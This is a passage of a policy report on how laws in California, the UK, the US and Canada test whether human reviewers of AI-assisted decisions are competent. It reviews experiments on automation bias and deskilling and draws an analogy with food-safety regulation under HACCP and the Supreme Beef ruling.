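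Suppose a letting company in California uses software to score applicants for its flats, and an employee makes the final choice. If she meets the three conditions, the software doesn't count as automated decision-making technology. If she doesn't know what a score of 62 means, it does, and the company owes applicants further rights, including notice and, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a way to appeal.

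The company may employ a reviewer who understands nothing, or no reviewer at all, as long as it gives applicants the notice and the other rights. It breaks the law only if it withholds those rights while relying on a reviewer who doesn't qualify. Competence is therefore a condition for an exemption. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the deployer of a high-risk system is in breach if its overseer is incompetent, whatever else the deployer does.

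A good argument for this design is that the state does not have to decide how much every reviewer should know, and a business that finds it too expensive to ensure competence can protect people in another way. A small letting company, for example, might find it easier to send a notice and handle a few appeals than to test its only employee.

The drawback is that the business first decides for itself whether its reviewer qualifies. If it decides that she does, these rules don't require it to tell applicants that software scored them. Applicants then have little reason to complain and the regulator has little reason to investigate, so the businesses with the least competent reviewers may be the hardest to find.

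The first condition is worded more like an outcome duty than Canada's. It concerns what the reviewer knows, so a certificate would not help a business whose reviewer could not explain a score. But the regulations do not specify how to prove that knowledge, and lawyers are already describing the condition as a matter of training. An article in the National Law Review advises companies to ensure that "human reviewers are trained to interpret and utilize" the output. A company that follows this advice will have a course record to show an investigator, but the regulations require knowledge. The second condition may do more to catch wrong scores, because the reviewer must also analyse the applicant's file.

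The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the regulations, approved them in July 2025. The adopted version gives businesses until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions, so there is no enforcement record yet. In *Automated decision making under the microscope*, the law firm Lowenstein had expected the regulations to take effect from 1 January 2026.

### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

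UK law works similarly. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, to define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law used to prohibit most solely automated decisions with serious effects. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, organisations have been allowed to make them since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards.

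The statutory phrase does not mention competence. The expectation of competence comes from draft guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that a reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks", consider the relevant data and have the discretion to alter the outcome. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human was involved.

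"Trained" describes a step the employer has taken, while "qualified" is less clear because it might mean holding a certificate or simply being able to do the work. A record of each decision is more useful to an inspector than either term, because it could show, for example, that a caseworker opened the tenant's payslips before agreeing with the software. If the record shows only that she clicked "agree", it proves little more than that she was present.

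The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists refusing housing support as an example of a decision with legal effect. If the caseworker does not understand the software behind a refusal well enough to question it, the decision may count as solely automated. The agency must then give the tenant an explanation specific to her case, let her present her side and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if she asks.

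According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the person who reconsiders the case should also be "suitably trained and qualified", although the draft no longer mentions the system's logic. An agency therefore needs a competent reviewer only for tenants who ask for a review, not for every application. The ICO also wants organisations to monitor these reviews, because frequent reversals may point to faults in the software. This monitoring provides evidence from real cases, but only from those that someone challenged.

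Organisations have more at stake when a decision relies even partly on sensitive data such as health records. The law then permits solely automated processing only under narrow conditions, such as explicit consent. An agency that used a tenant's disability records and wrongly believed its human review was meaningful might have no legal basis for the decision.

The statute is in force, but the guidance on it was still unfinished in late 2026. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *New ICO guidance on ADM* that the ICO's positions might change. On 30 September the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".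 A statutory code of practice is to follow, and *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a call for evidence that will inform it.

### What British employers could show

The ICO has examined how employers use automated tools to recruit staff, which gives some idea of how a test of meaningful involvement works in practice. Its main finding, in *Recruitment rewired*, was that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Many had not realised this and thought their tools only supported decisions that people made.

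They based their argument on a procedure in which hiring managers had to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand those who would go through to the next stage. But in the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. It frequently saw evidence that managers focused on the top of the list and were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates at all, which in effect let the software reject them.

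An example in the ICO's *Key findings* shows why. A company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. A manager who spent five minutes on each application would need more than 830 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and the company presumably bought the tool to avoid that work.

Neither a course nor an examination would give a hiring manager time to open all those applications. A record of each review could reveal the problem, for example by showing 9,000 rejections in one afternoon. The ICO looked at procedures, not results, so its findings don't show how many good candidates were rejected.

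These employers did not think the rules on automated decisions applied, so they had not put the required safeguards in place. Candidates therefore had neither human judgement nor the safeguards meant to replace it, although many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. California's exemption could lead employers to make the same mistake. In *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reads the ICO's report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow.

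Employers' accounts are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its output and 67 per cent reported significant checking. The survey doesn't contradict the recruitment findings, because it covers many uses of AI that involve no decisions about people. But the recruiters also believed that someone was checking. The same assessment reports that only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and infers that true use is low because many systems keep a human involved. The recruitment findings make that inference doubtful, since a business that overrates its reviewers will not report its automated decisions.

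Only M-25-21 expressly calls for assessing the people who use the system, and none of the four rules calls for measuring what share of the system's errors those people catch.

| Rule | Evidence about the reviewer | Who must hold it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, US federal agencies | Training record, plus an assessment of unspecified kind | The agency, for OMB | The agency must stop using the AI, unless it has a waiver |
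| Canadian directive, 2023 version | None at level I, system documentation at II, course completion at III, verified completion at IV | The department, for the Treasury Board | Any measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate |
| California regulations | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output, with no set form of proof | The business | The business owes consumers notice and other rights |
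| UK GDPR, with the ICO's draft guidance | Training and qualification, plus a record of each review | The organisation making the decision | The decision may count as solely automated, so the safeguards apply |

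## Experiments on whether training helps people catch AI errors

Rules on human oversight rely on competent people to catch an AI system's mistakes, and many rely on training to make people competent. Researchers can test both assumptions by planting errors in a system's advice and counting how often people act on them. The results only partly support the assumption that competent people catch mistakes, and few experiments directly test whether training makes people competent.

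The experiments measure what people know about AI, how well they do the underlying task, and how often they notice that the AI is wrong.

### Physicians who had taken an AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial run in summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

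Three doctors graded the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

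The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger, because the second group also received good advice on three cases. If the planted errors caused the whole gap, physicians lost about 28 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

Physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after twenty hours of training, which included how to judge AI output. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. A separate trial with 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all of them already had AI training. Qazi and colleagues could have measured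 the course's effect by giving it to half of the physicians after the test instead of before.

Their trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it could not show whether bad advice is worse than none. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure how they performed without AI. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but with wrong advice they did significantly worse than alone.

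### Knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an early warning about introductory courses. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft and had a few seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

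People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. If the pattern also holds for individuals as they learn, a two-hour course could make a sceptical novice rely on AI more than she should. But the survey compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course. It also included very few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, according to a follow-up by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

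In the follow-up, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where students learn about both AI and military decision-making. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to get the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

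The cadets were also better at using information about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

This is some of the most encouraging evidence that education can help, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They also took the survey three years later than the public did, after ChatGPT had become familiar. After Kahn and colleagues controlled for which group a person belonged to, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor accuracy in five practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice better because of their general training, the way the academy selects them, or how seriously they took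 the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer was already right and so had nothing to change.

People's opinion of their own AI literacy is an even poorer guide. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once per problem. ChatGPT alone solved only 13.65 problems on average, so the researchers did not need to plant errors. Participants solved 12.98 on average but believed they had solved 16.5. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59 per cent described relying on it heavily, often by pasting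 in the question and accepting the answer.

Participants then rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores by more (a correlation of 0.21) but did not solve more problems (−0.06). In a second study with 452 people, half of them using ChatGPT, the researchers offered extra pay for accurate estimates of their scores and found almost the same correlations (0.20 and −0.04).

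A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people, so it is weak evidence that learning about AI makes anyone overconfident. In the second study, people overestimated their scores by about as much without ChatGPT (3.9 problems) as with it (3.8). The near-zero correlation with performance matters more to an employer, because it means that a confident self-assessment is almost no guide to how well someone works with the system.

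Fernandes and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer on a scale up to 100. In the second study, ChatGPT users averaged 86 when right and 83 when wrong. An office that asks caseworkers to send on only the files they feel unsure about would therefore miss many errors.

These studies are stronger evidence against self-ratings than against examinations. Kahn and colleagues tested knowledge with only two questions, and a longer exam about the particular system might better predict who catches errors. Still, none of the studies found that people who knew more about AI in general were better at catching its mistakes.

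### Skill in the underlying task

Skill in the task itself has a clearer effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

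| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, beginners and experts got similar results. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would conclude that they were equally competent. Their results differed only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

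The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, so the percentages don't apply to clinical practice. If errors were rarer, people might do better because the system would mislead them less often, or they might do worse because they would stop looking for errors. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others.

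The people who benefit most from an AI system may also depend most on its accuracy. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains. A welfare agency that hires less experienced caseworkers because the software makes them productive would weaken its own ability to catch the software's errors.

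In Kahn and colleagues' study, people who did well in practice followed wrong advice about as often as others, which seems to contradict this. But five rounds of matching aircraft to a picture show much less skill than a career in radiology does. If an employer can't test people with planted errors, a test of the task is probably better evidence of competence than a test of AI knowledge. It is still a weak substitute for planted errors, since an experienced radiologist who would pass it might follow half the wrong suggestions she sees.

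### Professionals warned that the AI could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what overseers do when they know about a fault in advance. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, based on the applicants' age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

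About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups how their system worked, and warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference. Professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. But even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, since people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025)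 concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The professionals received a one-line warning rather than a course, and they had a reason to ignore it. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, and most participants would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Training that explains discrimination would not remove that incentive.

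Discrimination is also hard to catch one case at a time. If the AI recommends a man over a similar woman, that recommendation may be defensible on its own, and the bias shows only across many decisions. A caseworker could pass a test on forty separate files and still approve recommendations that disadvantage a group of tenants. To test for this, an examiner would have to vary only the nationality in otherwise identical files, or compare refusal rates between groups over several months.

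### Training that changed what people did

Some training seems to work. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that after a workshop on AI literacy, students regulated their use of a language model better during a science task. Their questionnaire ratings of their own AI skills hardly changed, and the ratings predicted neither how they used the model nor how well they did the task. An employer who judged the workshop by a feedback form would have missed its effect. However, the participants were students learning to use an assistant, so the result may not apply to professionals checking decisions about other people.

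The most promising approach in principle is to practice on the system's real mistakes, with feedback. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for something like this. They wanted to know whether their AI-supported decisions had turned out to be correct, and when to override the system. In most offices, a caseworker who confirms a wrong refusal won't find out unless the tenant appeals, so years of experience may teach her little about where the software fails.

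Using a faulty system does not by itself teach people to catch its errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even though they received an explanation of the algorithm and worked with it over several rounds. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) cites another online experiment in which participants could neither identify wrong recommendations nor improve on them.

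How people use an AI's advice may matter more than what they are told about it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. An agency could apply this by having caseworkers write down their own decisions before they see the software's recommendation.

Medical schools have begun to build such exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attend a lecture on AI's limits and then work with a chatbot on a diagnostic exercise. In a welfare office, the equivalent would be for caseworkers to decide a set of old cases, learning after each one whether the software was right and, if it wasn't, how they could have spotted the error.

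None of these experiments compares such practice with an ordinary lecture and then tests people on newly planted errors some weeks later. Regulators would learn most about which training to require from that comparison. Until someone runs it, a rule that prescribes a particular course is based on a guess about what works. Requiring employers to show what share of errors their staff catch would let them try different courses and keep the ones that raise it.

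### Skill can fade once people use AI

A person who is competent when she starts overseeing a system may not stay competent. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), written by a gastroenterologist, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths. The centres then performed some examinations with the AI and some without.

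Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

Zhou urges caution because the study was observational. The patients differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for several differences, but others may remain. They also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall.

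Another study, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients at the start improved, even when they worked without the AI. Doctors below that threshold neither improved significantly nor got worse. The team included developers of the AI system, so it had an interest in the result.

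Loss of skill is therefore plausible but not established. Neither study measured whether doctors noticed the AI's mistakes, but the mammogram experiment suggests that people with less skill in the task are easier to mislead. If that holds for colonoscopy, doctors who had lost skill would miss more of the growths that the AI missed.

If Budzyń and colleagues are right, a certificate of competence from autumn 2021 would have been out of date by the following spring. Even that possibility counts against relying on a single test, and the yearly assessment that Interface proposes for overseers of high-risk systems might also be too infrequent. A one-off course has the same weakness, and repeating the slides each year would not give a doctor practice in finding adenomas.

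Retesting doctors by tracking their detection rates at work would be slow. To detect a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in one doctor with the usual statistical reliability, a hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI before the change and another 820 after it. The doctors in the Polish study averaged 34 each in the second period. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known adenomas would be much faster, but it would not test how well they handle the instrument.

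Regular work without AI might preserve skill and measure it. A welfare agency could withhold the software's recommendation on every tenth file until the caseworker had decided, and have a colleague check a sample of those decisions. This would use up some of the time the software saves. Okumura and colleagues' results suggest that weaker overseers need this unaided work most, because using the AI did not teach them much.

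### When the system is better than the overseer

So far, competence has meant being able to see that the AI is wrong, but it is not obvious how someone could do that when the AI is usually better at the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes a trial in which some physicians had access to a language model and others had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that access to the model made almost no difference among the 50 participants. Physicians with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, even though the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it.

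The gap has since grown. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal Science that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials, and on 80 per cent of more typical emergency cases, against 47 per cent.

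The physicians in that comparison were diagnosing patients, not checking the AI, so their scores don't measure how often they would catch its errors. But the scores do show the danger of a simple rule such as "override whenever you disagree". A physician who always replaced the system's emergency diagnoses with her own would reduce accuracy from 80 to 47 per cent.

An overseer can still improve on a system that is more accurate than she is if she overrides it selectively. Suppose the system is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and she corrects half of its 200 errors. This adds 100 correct decisions, but she loses that gain if she also overturns 100 of the 800 right answers, or 12.5 per cent. If the system is right in 950 cases, correcting half of its errors adds only 25 correct decisions, and she loses that gain if she overturns 2.6 per cent of the right answers. In general, she improves accuracy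 only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors she corrects and *f* is the share of right answers she overturns.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan, an overseer may be right to intervene more often. She can also order another test or ask a specialist instead of replacing the AI's answer. But a pass mark based only on errors caught becomes more misleading as systems improve, because unnecessary overrides cause a growing share of the harm.

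Competence might then mean recognising particular kinds of failure, not outperforming the system overall. A physician who could not have made a rare diagnosis herself can still notice that a blood result belongs to another patient, or that the patient is allergic to the proposed drug. The caseworker can notice that the software has confused two tenants, even if it applies the housing rules more consistently than she does. An examiner can plant such faults in test files and count how many the caseworker finds.

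That test is useful only if the system fails in those ways. If most of its remaining errors are subtle misjudgements that only a better diagnostician would see, an overseer could find every planted mix-up and still make patients hardly any safer. The examiner should therefore draw the planted errors from a sample of the system's actual mistakes and replace them as the system changes. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so a test of easy errors would overstate how well they catch mistakes in practice.

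The most direct evidence would come from comparing the system alone with the system plus its overseer, on the same cases with known answers. Fernandes and colleagues did this with their logic problems, and on average people using ChatGPT scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone. Walter argued in 2023 that organisations should use human overseers only where such overseers have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand. Green similarly proposed testing oversight before adopting a tool.

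Even if the overseer adds no accuracy in such a trial, an agency may want a person to hear the tenant's side or take responsibility for the decision. Those are good reasons to employ her, but they require different skills, and neither a training record nor a high score on planted errors would show that she has them.

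## Food safety: hazard plans, contamination limits and certified managers

Food regulators have imposed both kinds of duty for decades, often on the same business. An American meat plant must plan how to control hazards, and for a few years it could also lose its inspectors for exceeding a limit on Salmonella. A restaurant may have to train its cooks and employ a manager who has passed an exam. Researchers who study these rules mostly count bacteria, illnesses or unsafe practices, so their results are only indirect evidence of what anyone understood.

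### How a hazard plan works

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is the standard method of planning for food safety. A law that requires it is management-based regulation, since each business draws up its own plan. A supermarket deli that makes chicken salad would go through seven steps:

1. Analyse the hazards. Raw chicken may carry Salmonella, and bacteria can multiply in cooked chicken that cools too slowly.
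2. Find the critical control points, the steps where the deli must control a hazard or lose the chance. Here they are cooking, cooling and cold storage.
3. Set a critical limit for each. The chicken must reach 74 °C, then cool from 57 °C to 21 °C within two hours and to 5 °C within six hours in all.
4. Monitor the limits. A cook puts a thermometer into every batch and writes down the reading.
5. Decide in advance what to do about a failure. If a batch reads 68 °C, the cook keeps cooking it. If it cooled too slowly, she throws it away.
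6. Verify that the plan works. The manager checks the thermometer's accuracy, compares the log with what the cooks do, and sometimes sends a sample to a laboratory.
7. Keep records of all this for inspectors.

The method suits cooking because a cook can check the critical limit with a thermometer in seconds, and because food scientists know which temperatures kill the bacteria. A welfare agency could write a similar plan for its benefits software, with the caseworker's review of each recommended refusal as the control point, but the critical limit would be much harder to set. The agency could easily monitor a minimum of ten minutes per file, but nobody knows whether ten minutes is enough to catch a wrong recommendation. For the verification step, the agency would have to plant errors in some files and see how many the caseworker caught, because training records alone wouldn't show whether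 she could catch them.

### The 1996 rule for meat and poultry

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry plants. LSU Law Center's *Supreme Beef Processors v DOA* describes the new system as a replacement for inspectors' traditional examination of carcasses by eye, which cannot reveal bacteria. An archived USDA fact sheet lists the rule's four parts: written sanitation procedures, HACCP plans, testing for E. coli and limits on Salmonella.

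The plants tested for E. coli themselves, looking for ordinary strains that indicate faecal contamination, and the rule treated the results as a guide to how well they were controlling their process. The government tested for Salmonella. According to the USDA, the Salmonella limits were meant to verify that the HACCP plans were effective, and it chose Salmonella because nearly all types of raw meat and poultry carry enough of it to detect. The rule therefore combined a duty to plan with a duty to meet limits, and a plant whose meat kept failing could not satisfy the government with a good plan alone.

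The Salmonella limit for raw ground beef was 7.5 per cent of samples. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later explained that the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) took this figure from its estimate of how common Salmonella was in ground beef nationally. The limit compared a plant with the rest of its industry and did not show whether its beef was safe. A regulator could set a pass mark for AI overseers in the same way, using the average share of errors caught by people doing similar work. That would be simple, but if the average overseer misses half of the software's errors, an overseer who passes may miss half of them too.

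A plant that failed three consecutive series of tests lost its inspectors, without whom it could not legally sell meat. The regulation treated the third failure as proof that the plant's HACCP plan was inadequate, regardless of what the plan said.

Giving plants three chances protected them from failing through bad luck. A plant passed a series for ground beef if no more than five of 53 samples were positive. A plant with Salmonella in exactly 7.5 per cent of its beef, the permitted level, would still fail about one series in five, but it would fail three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. The extra chances also made the test more lenient towards bad plants. One with twice the permitted contamination would fail about 83 per cent of series, but would have only a 56 per cent chance of failing the first three. An employer that lets caseworkers retake a test faces the same trade-off,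 since each extra attempt passes some good overseers who had been unlucky and some poor ones who should have failed.

### Supreme Beef and the limits of enforcement

Supreme Beef Processors, a meat-grinding company in Texas, adopted its HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS began testing its beef that November, and the plant failed. Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture* says FSIS gave the company until 25 October 1999 to show that its controls were adequate or that it met the limit. The company promised to meet the limit within 180 days but did not explain how. It sued on the day FSIS planned to withdraw its inspectors.

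Supreme Beef Processors argued that the Salmonella was already in the meat when it arrived. Grinding doesn't kill the bacteria as cooking does, so a clean plant that buys contaminated beef will sell contaminated beef. The appeals court agreed in December 2001. CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reports that, according to the judges, the meat inspection statute does not let the department regulate characteristics that raw materials had before they reached the plant. Judge Higginbotham's opinion in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001) upheld a lower court's decision to strike down the regulations.

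The ruling was about what the statute allowed, not whether the limit was good policy. There is a decent case for the limit. A grinder can't kill Salmonella, but it can test deliveries, change suppliers or pay more for cleaner beef, and a limit on Salmonella in its product gives it a reason to do so.

The same problem arises with overseers, since a caseworker has no more control over the recommendations she receives than the grinder's staff have over the beef. The number of wrongful refusals would be a fairer measure of the agency, which chose the software, than of the caseworker. An examiner can test individual caseworkers more fairly by giving them all the same files with planted errors.

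After the ruling, USDA could no longer suspend inspection solely because a plant had failed the Salmonella standard in government tests. According to the fact sheet, the agency could still act on violations of the sanitation and HACCP rules, including a plant's failure to collect and analyse its own samples. The Salmonella standard therefore remained mainly as a source of evidence, while the duties USDA could enforce by withdrawing inspectors concerned the plant's processes.

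A regulator that wants to enforce an outcome needs a statute that clearly allows it. EU regulators may have a stronger legal basis for enforcing overseers' competence than US regulators had for enforcing Salmonella limits, because Article 26(2) of the AI Act explicitly requires competence. A national authority that set its own pass mark could still face a legal challenge like Supreme Beef's.

### Salmonella standards since 2025

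In August 2024, FSIS tried to restore an enforceable Salmonella limit for poultry. Its proposal would have treated raw chicken and turkey products as adulterated, and so barred their sale, depending on the amount and strains of Salmonella they carried. The threshold for the amount was 10 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) per gram, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. The proposal would have turned a standard for judging a plant's performance over many samples into a condition for selling the product.

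FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025. *FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework* (Super, 2025), a chicken industry notice, quotes FSIS's list of the issues that drew the most comments, which included the agency's legal authority to set such standards. FSIS said it would instead evaluate whether to update its existing performance standards for poultry (*Special Alert*, FSIS, 2025). It then called a public meeting on the subject for January 2026 (*USDA Hosts Salmonella Showdown for Poultry Producers*, PolicyRisk, 2025).

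For now, the agency relies partly on publicity. It sorts poultry plants into three categories by how their Salmonella results compare with the standard, and publishes each plant's category. A plant in the worst category doesn't lose its inspectors for that reason alone, but its customers can see the rating. Publicity of this kind depends on accurate data. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) announced revised postings for August and September 2025, after the agency discovered that more than 4,000 samples from that June and July had been mishandled in its data.

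A government that lacked the power to set a pass mark could adopt a similar compromise by publishing overseers' results for each office. A benefits agency could report the share of planted errors each office caught. It would need to test enough files per office to avoid shaming one for bad luck, and to give every office the same test so that none could improve its position by choosing easy errors.

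### Whether the plans made food safer

National illness figures don't show clearly how much the 1996 rule achieved. The rule introduced four measures together, so a fall in illness afterwards could be due to the hazard plans, the cleaning procedures, either kind of testing, or all of them. Large plants had to comply in 1998, small ones in 1999 and the smallest in 2000, so researchers can compare plants already under the rule with plants not yet under it, but large plants differ from small ones in many other ways. Public health laboratories also began matching the genetic fingerprints of bacteria in 1996, which helped them link scattered cases to one source and could make recorded outbreaks rise even while food was getting safer.

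Illness is also an indirect measure of what happens in a plant, because a household that cooks its burgers thoroughly may never notice that the beef was contaminated. Contamination measured at the plant is a more direct measure of how well the hazard plan works, but as Supreme Beef showed, it also reflects what suppliers deliver.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most other food in the United States. Its report on restaurants (FDA, 2023) cites research that found positive effects from HACCP and research that describes poor implementation as a precursor to outbreaks. These findings are compatible because following a plan may well make a restaurant safer, but a law can more easily require a restaurant to write a plan than ensure that it follows the plan.

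Studies of restaurants usually count unsafe practices, which researchers can observe directly. But *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025* notes that simple inspection scores do not always correspond to outbreaks. For example, a missing date label may lower a restaurant's score without making anyone ill, and a restaurant that scores well may let a sick cook work the next morning.

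### Trained staff and examined managers

American food law often requires ordinary staff to be trained and the person in charge to take an examination. For example, the Virginia Department of Health's *Virginia Food Regulation Updates* (2026) explains that since 10 September 2026 the person in charge must ensure that food employees are trained to know the nine major allergens and the symptoms of an allergic reaction. An inspector could check this by asking for the training record or, just as quickly, by asking a waiter to name the allergens.

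A certified food protection manager has passed an accredited programme's test of food-safety knowledge. The Maryland Department of Health requires each retail food service establishment to have at least one person in charge with this certificate on site during all hours of operation. According to the FDA's summary of changes, the 2017 edition of the FDA's Food Code, a model for state and local governments to adopt, similarly made the person in charge the one who must hold the certificate.

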